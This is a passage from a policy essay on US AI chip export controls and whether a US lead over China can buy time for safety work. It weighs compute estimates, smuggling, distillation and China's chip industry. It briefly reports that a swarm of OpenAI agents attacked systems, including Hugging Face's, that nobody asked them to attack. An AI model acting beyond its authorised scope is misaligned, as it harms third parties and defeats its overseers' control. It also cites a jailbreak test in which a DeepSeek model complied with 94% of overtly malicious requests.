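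A person can consistently support export controls and oppose racing, because controls can extend the American lead without making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability in month 24 and Chinese developers in month 28. If the Americans speed up and get there in month 16, their lead grows from 4 months to 12, but the danger arrives 8 months sooner. If controls instead delay the Chinese developers to month 36, the lead is also 12 months, and the American date doesn't change. The Americans can then slow down by 6 months, reach the dangerous level in month 30, and still be 6 months ahead. Amodei similarly argued that the more a country accelerates, the less time it has to be careful.

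The controls are also meant to answer opponents of AI safety laws in the United States, who often say that China will jump ahead if the country slows itself down. Amodei told Schneider that this was "absolutely correct" so long as the two countries were evenly matched. A single law can assure American developers that their domestic competitors are taking the same precautions, but it cannot bind Chinese developers. If the controls gave the United States a comfortable lead, this would matter less, and Congress could regulate American companies without letting Chinese companies overtake them.

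On the fifth premise, Amodei thought in 2025 that there was little cooperation to lose. As he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when American delegations raised AI safety. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he thought worth having. But he said that really compelling evidence of a threat to every country might change both governments' minds. If so, losing cooperation does more harm as the evidence of danger grows, and an early 2025 estimate of that harm may now be too low.

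### What the lead is for

Amodei and his company have written about the controls repeatedly, and the purpose of the lead changes from one text to the next.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and people asked whether the controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that they mattered more than ever. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. Well-enforced controls would therefore determine whether China had such systems at about the same time as the United States (a "bipolar" world) or only the United States and its allies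 had them (a "unipolar" one).

In his essay, Amodei wanted a unipolar world. His stated goal was to keep China and other authoritarian states from military dominance, and he hoped a temporary lead could become durable, since AI can help build better AI. The essay contains the first two premises of the buying-time argument, but he does not propose using the lead to slow down.

That idea appeared within days, when Schneider asked Amodei how someone who had warned about racing could support the controls. Amodei said he had long held the view but was talking about it publicly for the first time. He was less confident than people who repeat the "two years, six months" line tend to be, saying that the plan "may be futile" and that it was hard to have both a lead and enough caution.

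Amodei argued again in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts democratic leadership first. A short section on safety argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without proper testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. In the paper's good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. Democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but no developer slows down. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

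The paper does give safety supporters a reason to care about which country leads, as well as the size of the lead. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers tried a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is decent evidence that Chinese developers did less to prevent misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of an AI system.

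In June, Amodei gave two more purposes for the controls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He listed them among policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep choices open until the risks are clearer. He also made them part of a plan for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would draw in other countries by putting those that stayed outside at a disadvantage. This is bargaining power too, though he aimed it at undecided countries more than at Beijing.

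The safety margin came up again on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

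His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but not to slowing down alone.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to bar sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that the full set of measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony".

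Part of this shift has a good explanation. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, the models were worth studying and an incident had frightened him. The audience probably matters too, since appeals to American leadership are better received in Washington than proposals to slow down.

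Still, the purposes conflict once the lead exists, much as the supporters' motives do. The United States cannot use the same months of its lead for safety work, hold on to them to stay dominant, and give them up in a deal with Beijing.

The bargaining purpose is the least developed. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls are not negotiable, the United States has to offer or threaten something else. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise makes reciprocal Chinese restraint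 a condition of an American slowdown. Neither proposal relies on the American lead alone to persuade Beijing.

### The arithmetic of the lead

In the simplest version, American developers stop improving their models for some months while Chinese developers keep improving theirs as fast as the Americans did before the stop. The remaining lead is the starting lead minus the length of the stop, and a negative number means China is ahead.

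| Starting lead | After a 6-month stop | After a 12-month stop | After a 24-month stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| 7 months | 1 | −5 | −17 |
| 4 months | −2 | −8 | −20 |

The top row contains Amodei's example from 2025. The bottom two rows are closer to the actual position. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's top models lagged by "several months or more". In May Anthropic put the US lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. The newest estimate here is from 29 October. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, described the lead in research and development as a few months. On these numbers, a six-month stop would use up all or nearly all of the lead.

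A bigger problem with the September proposal is that the present American lead is too short to allow an extra year or two. Anthropic thinks tighter rules could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but an extra year would use up all of a 12-month lead, and two years would use up all of a 24-month one. Either China has to slow down as well, or the controls have to lengthen the lead a great deal first. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which is plausible if China takes part but much harder to believe if only democracies do.

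The lead has not clearly grown, either. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's model close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and the May 2026 estimate of "several months" is no larger, although the two estimates measure somewhat different things. Chan attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute partly to the controls, and CNAS (2025) expected the gap to widen as the controls took effect. Whether they have had enough effect is a question about the argument's first two premises.

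Simple subtraction is unfair to the argument in one important way, however. It assumes that American developers stop completely and that the controls do nothing to Chinese developers in the meantime. Suppose instead that the Americans run at a fraction *p* of their full speed for *T* months, while the Chinese developers advance at a fraction *r* of full American speed. If the lead starts at *L* months, it ends at

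*L* + (*p* − *r*) × *T*.

An American lead of 4 months can grow even during a slowdown if controls hold Chinese developers to half of full American speed. If the Americans run at three-quarters speed for two years, they give up six months of progress, the same amount as in Amodei's example, but their lead grows to 4 + (0.75 − 0.5) × 24 = 10 months. If Chinese developers manage 90% of full American speed, the same slowdown leaves a lead of 0.4 months. A small lead today therefore does not refute the third premise, which depends more on whether the controls keep China moving more slowly than the United States year after year.

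The formula also gives the pace of Chinese progress that would meet Anthropic's target of a 12-24 month lead. If the lead was 5 months in May 2026 and American developers work at full speed, Chinese developers would have to average about 78% of the American pace for the lead to reach 12 months at the end of 2028, and about 40% for it to reach 24 months. The lead could also widen suddenly if the United States stopped distillation, since some of the quality of Chinese models comes from training on the outputs of American models.

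Parrack gives the best reason to think that the Chinese pace could stay low. He puts the American advantage in total AI compute at about 9 to 1, and calls this a multiyear lead. Developers now use AI to do much of their research, so more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments. Research speeds up by less than compute grows, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which makes *r* in the formula about 0.53. The American developer could then match the Chinese developer's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety work, security or serving customers.

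Parrack adds that a slowdown may set developers back less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argued in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agreed. The claim of an advantage is easier to defend for compute than for models.

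A lead of only a few months is surprisingly small for a 9-to-1 advantage in compute. In 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of four each year. At that rate, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute would be about 19 months behind, and one with 3.5 times less compute would be about 11 months behind. Both estimates are rough, but they are well above the observed lead. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, as well as to the talent of Chinese developers. If Anthropic is right, closing the loopholes could plausibly add most of a year to the lead.

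Theft is the weak point in the buying-time argument. As Parrack says, a lead is illusory if China can wipe it out overnight by stealing model weights or copying research secrets, and American developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state. But a developer that only copies can catch up with the leader and never overtake it, so it has to slow down when the leader does, which helps the argument. Chinese developers also do original work, so a long American slowdown would still have a downside, though a smaller one than the table suggests.

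None of this shows that American developers would slow down if they had the time, though there is a little evidence that they might. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic was already running a version of a "speed limit" on AI building the next AI by December 2026, but it was a 14-day version, much shorter than six months.

### Safety arguments that don't depend on spending the lead

Supporters also make other safety arguments for the chip controls, which can hold even if American developers never slow down. These arguments can also fail when the buying-time argument succeeds, so they are worth assessing separately.

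One argument is that the controls leave fewer developers to supervise. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company able to build models at or near the frontier. He told ChinaTalk that whether the Chinese company stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. A regulator can inspect five companies more easily than fifty, and an American regulator cannot inspect a Chinese company at all. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, a small number of developers, all in the United States, lead the field.

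Keeping AI developers within reach of American law does not help much until Congress passes rules for them to follow. Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, with a government power to block dangerous ones, but no such rules existed at the time, and in November he was still offering an outline for legislation. The Hugging Face attack came from one of the companies that American regulators could most easily have supervised. Until Congress acts, having fewer developers may only give more power to those that remain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting that power for Anthropic, according to the Global Times.

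A second argument is that the controls reduce the danger from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Anthropic points out that Chinese developers often release models this way even when the models have dangerous uses. If the controls keep those models weaker, they are less dangerous when released.

The best reply is that the controls only delay the release of a dangerous model. If Chinese developers are several months behind and publish what they build, everyone gets a given capability several months after the American developers do. The value of that delay depends on the danger. In cybersecurity it can be worth a lot, because defenders can fix bugs before such a model becomes freely available to attackers. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers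 of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

Amodei notes that attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders, so a delay of a few months may achieve very little. Chip controls on China also do nothing about open-weight models from other countries. The risk from Chinese open-weight models may shrink even without controls, since Anthropic itself observes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private.

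The remaining argument is that compute should stay where someone can regulate it, which is why siliconranch proposes letting Chinese companies rent chips but not buy them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was less worried about renting than about owning, because the operator can withdraw access at once. A company that rents chips keeps the model it has trained, but owning enough of them would let it make "model after model". Location matters even more if governments base safety rules on compute, as in Amodei's testing proposal, because they cannot enforce a threshold on training runs they cannot see.

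This argument supports strict limits on selling chips to China. It is harder to reconcile with limits on renting them, which Amodei and most other supporters now also want. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. Anthropic calls this a loophole, and under the buying-time argument it is one, because it speeds up Chinese AI. But renting also kept the training on hardware that the United States could reach through the operators. If those companies lose access, they have more reason to use smuggled or Chinese chips, and American regulators will see less of what they do. Safety supporters must weigh slowing Chinese developers against being able to watch them.

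## Whether the controls hold back Chinese AI

The buying-time argument starts from the claims that chip controls slow AI development in China and that this lengthens the US lead. There is good evidence that the controls have left Chinese developers short of compute. It is much harder to estimate how many months the shortage adds to the US lead, because Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones anyway.

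### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Anthropic's May 2026 paper supports its claim that the compute gap is widening with projections that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The projections come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the total processing performance of each chip in the two companies' published roadmaps by the number he expected the company to make.

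The specifications are public, but the quantities are estimates. The 4% and 2% figures come from a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei, in which it makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and then about 10 million. In McGuire's central scenario, Huawei makes half as many, and its share falls from below 3% to 1% by 2027. So Anthropic quoted the figures less favourable to its case, though it didn't mention that they were the high estimates.

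The generous scenario looks less generous now. It had Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has since adopted that figure as its own estimate. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million Huawei chips against 5.9 million from Nvidia. In H100 equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, or just under 4%, rising to 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Epoch based its Huawei figure on the total memory available from all sources, including Chinese factories, old stockpiles and smugglers.

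Two studies with different methods therefore agree fairly well about 2026. The 2% for 2027 is less certain, since it depends on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. Both comparisons also use rated performance, which makes Huawei's chips look better than they are in practice. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software widens the gap further.

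Neither study measures how much compute China has. The figures for Huawei's output exclude chips from other Chinese designers and, more importantly, every Nvidia chip that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. The figures for Nvidia's output exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### How much compute each country has

Anthropic also cites a study for the claim that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China. The number matches a result in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper's model counts only the chips each country would acquire in 2026, measured in equivalents of the B300, then Nvidia's flagship chip.

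IFP assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000, and that American customers would get three-quarters of the US chips that did not go to China. If Washington bans all exports and nobody smuggles, the US advantage is

0.75 × 6.89 ÷ 0.167 ≈ 31.

If smugglers take 4% of the American chips, China gets about 276,000 more, and the advantage falls to

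0.75 × 0.96 × 6.89 ÷ (0.167 + 0.276) ≈ 11.

If this is Anthropic's source, the 11-fold advantage comes from a scenario with an export ban and poor enforcement. In the same model, closing the loopholes, as Anthropic wants, would raise the advantage to 31-fold. A 4% leak removes almost two-thirds of the American advantage because China makes so few chips itself that smuggled ones would make up most of its new supply. But the 4% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it.

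The advantage also depends on technical choices. A second study that December, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), puts it at 21 to 49 times with no exports and no smuggling, depending on whether developers use the newest Nvidia chips for 8-bit calculations, which were then standard, or for faster but less precise 4-bit ones.

Estimates of all the compute that each country already has are lower. They include RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and the writer Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), only counts chips.

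| Estimate | What it compares | US advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFP, October 2025 | Chips acquired in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 times |
| IFP, October 2025 | Chips acquired in 2026, 4% smuggled | 11–12 times |
| RAND, May 2025 | Total compute | about 10 times |
| Parrack, October 2026 | Total AI compute | about 9 times |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Total compute | about 7 times |
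| CSIS, for the end of 2025 | Number of AI chips, whatever their speed | about 3 times |

These numbers mostly don't contradict each other. A count of chips treats an old, slow processor the same as a new one, and a country's total includes chips it bought before the rules tightened. Seven to nine times is the most relevant range for the compute that developers can use now, but it could be too high if it leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

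### The size of the leaks

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security gave a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Individual cases can be large. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $40,000 per B300 chip, that would be at most about 60,000 chips, and probably fewer, since servers contain other expensive parts. The alleged scheme could still amount to a fifth of the smuggling that IFP assumed for all of 2026.

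Remote access is harder to estimate, but it could easily matter as much. In IFP's model, a quarter of American chips go to customers outside the United States and China, or about 1.7 million B300-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese developers rented a tenth of that, they would gain as much compute as IFP expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce that year. The November 2026 rule is too new to have had much effect on remote access.

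Chip counts do not capture distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But developers use such data late in training, when a small number of good examples can improve a model a lot, so the volume is a poor guide to the benefit. Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. Distillation also requires some compute, so tighter chip controls would limit it somewhat.

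### How far behind Chinese models are

According to a 2026 Stanford University report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Pantheon Insights reports that the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points on the main benchmarks in March 2026, down from a double-digit lead two years earlier.

Percentage points are a bad measure of a lead, though. When the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores bunch together near the top, even if the models differ greatly on harder work. The index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* partly avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. On that index, Chinese models were about seven months behind the American frontier on average between 2023 and 2025, and never less than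 four months behind. In November 2026 Wang put the gap at six to nine months, which is a commentator's judgement but fits the earlier measurements.

The lag in months has been roughly stable for years while the controls became much stricter, which seems to count against the second premise. But American developers have been speeding up, so Chinese developers have had to speed up too to keep the lag constant. AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year before. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower stays seven months behind, the follower is twice as far behind in capability.

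Comparisons of public models also miss the models that companies haven't released. Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of the best Claude model on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too.

Chinese executives generally describe the chip shortage as serious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. At an event in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. He complained that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could use theirs for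 research. Tang Jie, the founder of the developer Zhipu, said at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening.

These people have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses their being behind and helps them ask for imports or subsidies. Anthropic points out that the Chinese voices calling the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who have the opposite incentive. The prices companies pay are better evidence than either group's statements. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much more if they could do without the compute.

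### What DeepSeek showed

A gap of six to nine months could mean that the controls are failing, either because chips matter less than supporters think or because the controls leak and Chinese developers get most of what they need anyway. It could also mean that the controls are working well and that there would be no gap without them. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating what Chinese developers would have built with free access to chips, which nobody can observe.

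People argue most about R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek's cheap training run is weak evidence that the controls failed. The reported $5.6 million leaves out staff, failed experiments and buying the chips. Training costs were also falling everywhere. If they fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed at the time, then even a developer with no special insight should be able to match an American model that is 7 to 10 months old for a third to a half of what it cost to train.

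DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China only until October 2023, and its engineers put a lot of work into getting around the chips' slower data exchange. Because clusters last for years, DeepSeek could keep using these chips after the government replaced the badly drafted rule that had allowed their sale. R1 was therefore a test of the old rule, and it came too early to test the replacement.

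R1 refutes the prediction that the controls would keep Chinese developers far from the frontier, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because DeepSeek might have done better with more chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named compute as a constraint in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2.

The release of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, restarted the argument in the summer of 2026. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. The newer models are a better test of the controls than R1 because their developers had to work under the stricter rules. The evidence suggests that the controls leak rather than that they fail to constrain Chinese developers. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model as of May on American chips that are banned from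 sale to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were training theirs in Southeast Asia. Companies would not take that trouble or legal risk if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough.

### What China would have without the controls

Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even without the controls, because they have less money. Kyle Chan attributed their compute shortage to both the controls and limited capital in his April 2026 testimony, which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

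The AI Futures Project's estimates make it possible to roughly separate the two causes. American companies reportedly spent about four times as much as Chinese ones on AI chips in 2025. If Chinese companies also paid 60% more for each unit of compute, American companies bought 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, the same spending would have bought American companies about four times as much compute as Chinese ones. In one of IFP's scenarios, China buys 26% of Nvidia's output, as it did before the controls, and the US advantage in new compute is also about fourfold.

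The actual advantage is seven to nine times, so this suggests that the controls have roughly doubled the American advantage in compute. The estimate is crude, and its weakest step is assuming that Chinese spending would be the same without the controls. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. If he is right, they would spend more without the controls, and the controls have widened the American advantage by more than the estimate suggests.

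Chinese companies' access to US chips also depends on Beijing. In May 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's permission, according to Forkast. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that selling the maximum of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. The same chips would add about as much compute as Huawei makes in a year, based on Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output.

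In late 2025, McGuire and IFP both expected Chinese refusals of American chips to be a bargaining tactic. IFP thought the refusals would be brief or limited, which now looks wrong. Part of the current shortage is Beijing's choice, so analysts who attribute all of it to American rules overstate what the rules achieve.

Chinese developers may also be putting less effort into reaching the frontier than the comparison assumes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The lag is an effect of the controls where the constraints caused that choice, but not where Beijing would have preferred those goals anyway.

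### Whether better algorithms make chips matter less

A more basic objection is that chips are becoming less important. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. His post is in tension with the company's policy paper from seven months earlier, which said that most gains had historically come from simply using more compute. Both statements may be true, since they cover different periods, but the more recent period is the better guide to what the controls can do now.

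Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that many in 100 days. Those chips represent roughly 3% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. No realistic version of the controls could stop a rich Chinese company from assembling enough chips for one such run. The controls can only restrict the compute available for experiments beforehand, failed attempts, and serving the model to customers afterwards, which is what Lin was complaining about.

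The effect of algorithmic progress on the lead can be worked out roughly. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *a*, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *g*. The follower can match a model that the leader has already built after

ln *R* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *g*) years.

The value of *a* is disputed. Amodei's guess was 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about 6, using a statistical method that puts many benchmarks on one scale. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for about 60 for catching up with a capability that someone has already reached. One commenter objected that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive this result, because they made up for poor algorithms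 with huge amounts of compute and were easy to match with less. That seems right, so 60 is probably much too high as a general rate. But catching up is easier than getting there first, so the true catch-up rate could well be above 6.

The table shows the follower's lag if its compute doubles every year. It covers a ninefold disadvantage, about the national ratio, and the 3.5-fold disadvantage that Parrack estimates between a leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart. The last column gives the extra lag when controls double the disadvantage, whatever its starting size.

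| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Lag at 9 times less compute | Lag at 3.5 times less compute | Added by doubling the disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 60 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |

The 3.5-fold column is probably the better guide, because models are trained by companies rather than countries. With the two lower values of *a*, it gives a lag of six or seven months, close to the observed one. We should expect a gap this small if compute matters a good deal and algorithms improve quickly, so it could arise even if the controls haven't failed. But if the controls have doubled the American advantage, they account for only about two to four months of the lead, far short of the year or two that Anthropic hopes for.

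This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress is equal on both sides. Anthropic's policy paper argues instead that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Kaplan's post is compatible with this, since he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar assumption, using a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. In the model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so slower growth in compute means slower progress altogether. The model assumes that software cannot keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, so it is better at showing what follows from the compounding view than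 at testing it.

Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found evidence against a strong version of that view. He catalogued 36 algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Developers limited to eight H100s could have produced about half of them, and every serious Chinese developer has far more than that. However, the compute used to develop the innovations that required a substantial amount was doubling every year.

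Human researchers made the discoveries in Barnett's data. Now that AI does much of the research, compounding should be stronger. If Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times faster research is right, the lead should grow by almost six months every year. But the estimates of the lead for early 2025 and November 2026 are nearly the same, so it has not yet grown at that rate.

One possible reason is that AI has only recently become good enough at research for the effect to appear. Another is that American discoveries reach China quickly, through published papers, employees who change jobs, distillation and theft. In that case Chinese developers benefit from experiments run on American chips, and tighter chip controls will keep adding only a few months to the American lead. Protecting research secrets would then lengthen the lead more than blocking another shipment of chips. If the discoveries stay secret,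 the same chip controls become more valuable every year.

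## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Many critics think the controls speed up indigenization, which is China's replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own. If the controls do bring forward the day when China can do without American chips, that would outweigh a few extra months of lead. The critics have a strong case about demand, because the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not win before. But the controls also restrict the machines and memory those chipmakers need, which tends to slow indigenization.

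### How a ban can help local chipmakers

The mechanism has four steps:

1. The ban takes the better foreign product off the market.
2. Companies that would have bought it buy local chips instead, even if these are slower and harder to program.
3. The local makers earn more, and they learn from their new customers where the chips and software fail.
4. The government, now convinced that foreign supply can stop at any time, adds money and political priority.

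Customers give Chinese chipmakers feedback as well as revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Huawei can fix such problems faster when demanding customers run into them, which they won't do if they train on Nvidia chips.

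Direct evidence supports the middle steps. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would all prefer Nvidia's best chips, but they are ordering from Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that, because of these orders, Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

The second step holds only in part, though, because Chinese companies can still get Nvidia chips. The same three companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The list price of those orders is over $35 billion, almost three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips all year. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that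 every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. A company that smuggles or rents its chips has less need for Huawei's. Loopholes in the controls therefore also reduce the boost to Chinese chipmakers, and the November 2026 rule on remote access, if it works, should strengthen both the controls and that boost.

Charles Sun, who studies relations between the Chinese state and business, argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) that controls increase both sales of domestic chips and the state's power over Chinese firms. In his account, controls make foreign chips scarce, so firms depend more on domestic compute, whose price and availability the state influences. This dependence gives firms a reason to pursue the state's priorities without being ordered to. To meet the benchmarks that bring more state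 support, they acquire capabilities by every available route, including distillation of American models. Washington responds to the distillation with tighter controls, and the cycle repeats.

Sun's best evidence is local subsidies. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it doesn't, and Hangzhou offers 30% and 20%. A firm in the Beijing zone that chooses domestic chips therefore pays 60% of its bill instead of 70%. That saving of about a seventh would not make up for a chip that does 60% of an H100's work at the same price, so the subsidies alone would probably not have moved many buyers away from Nvidia. The scarcity of Nvidia chips did more, which supports Sun's claim that the controls make the subsidies more effective.

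Other parts of the theory are weaker. Sun cites Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing barred its founders from leaving China and, in April 2026, ordered the parties to withdraw. But Manus built its product on American models and had little need for subsidized Chinese chips, so Beijing's hold over it can't have come from chip scarcity. Sun also says the loop works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models, and he thinks they still are. But if the leading Chinese models were trained on American chips, domestic chips have not yet been shown to be good enough.

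### What China was doing before 2022

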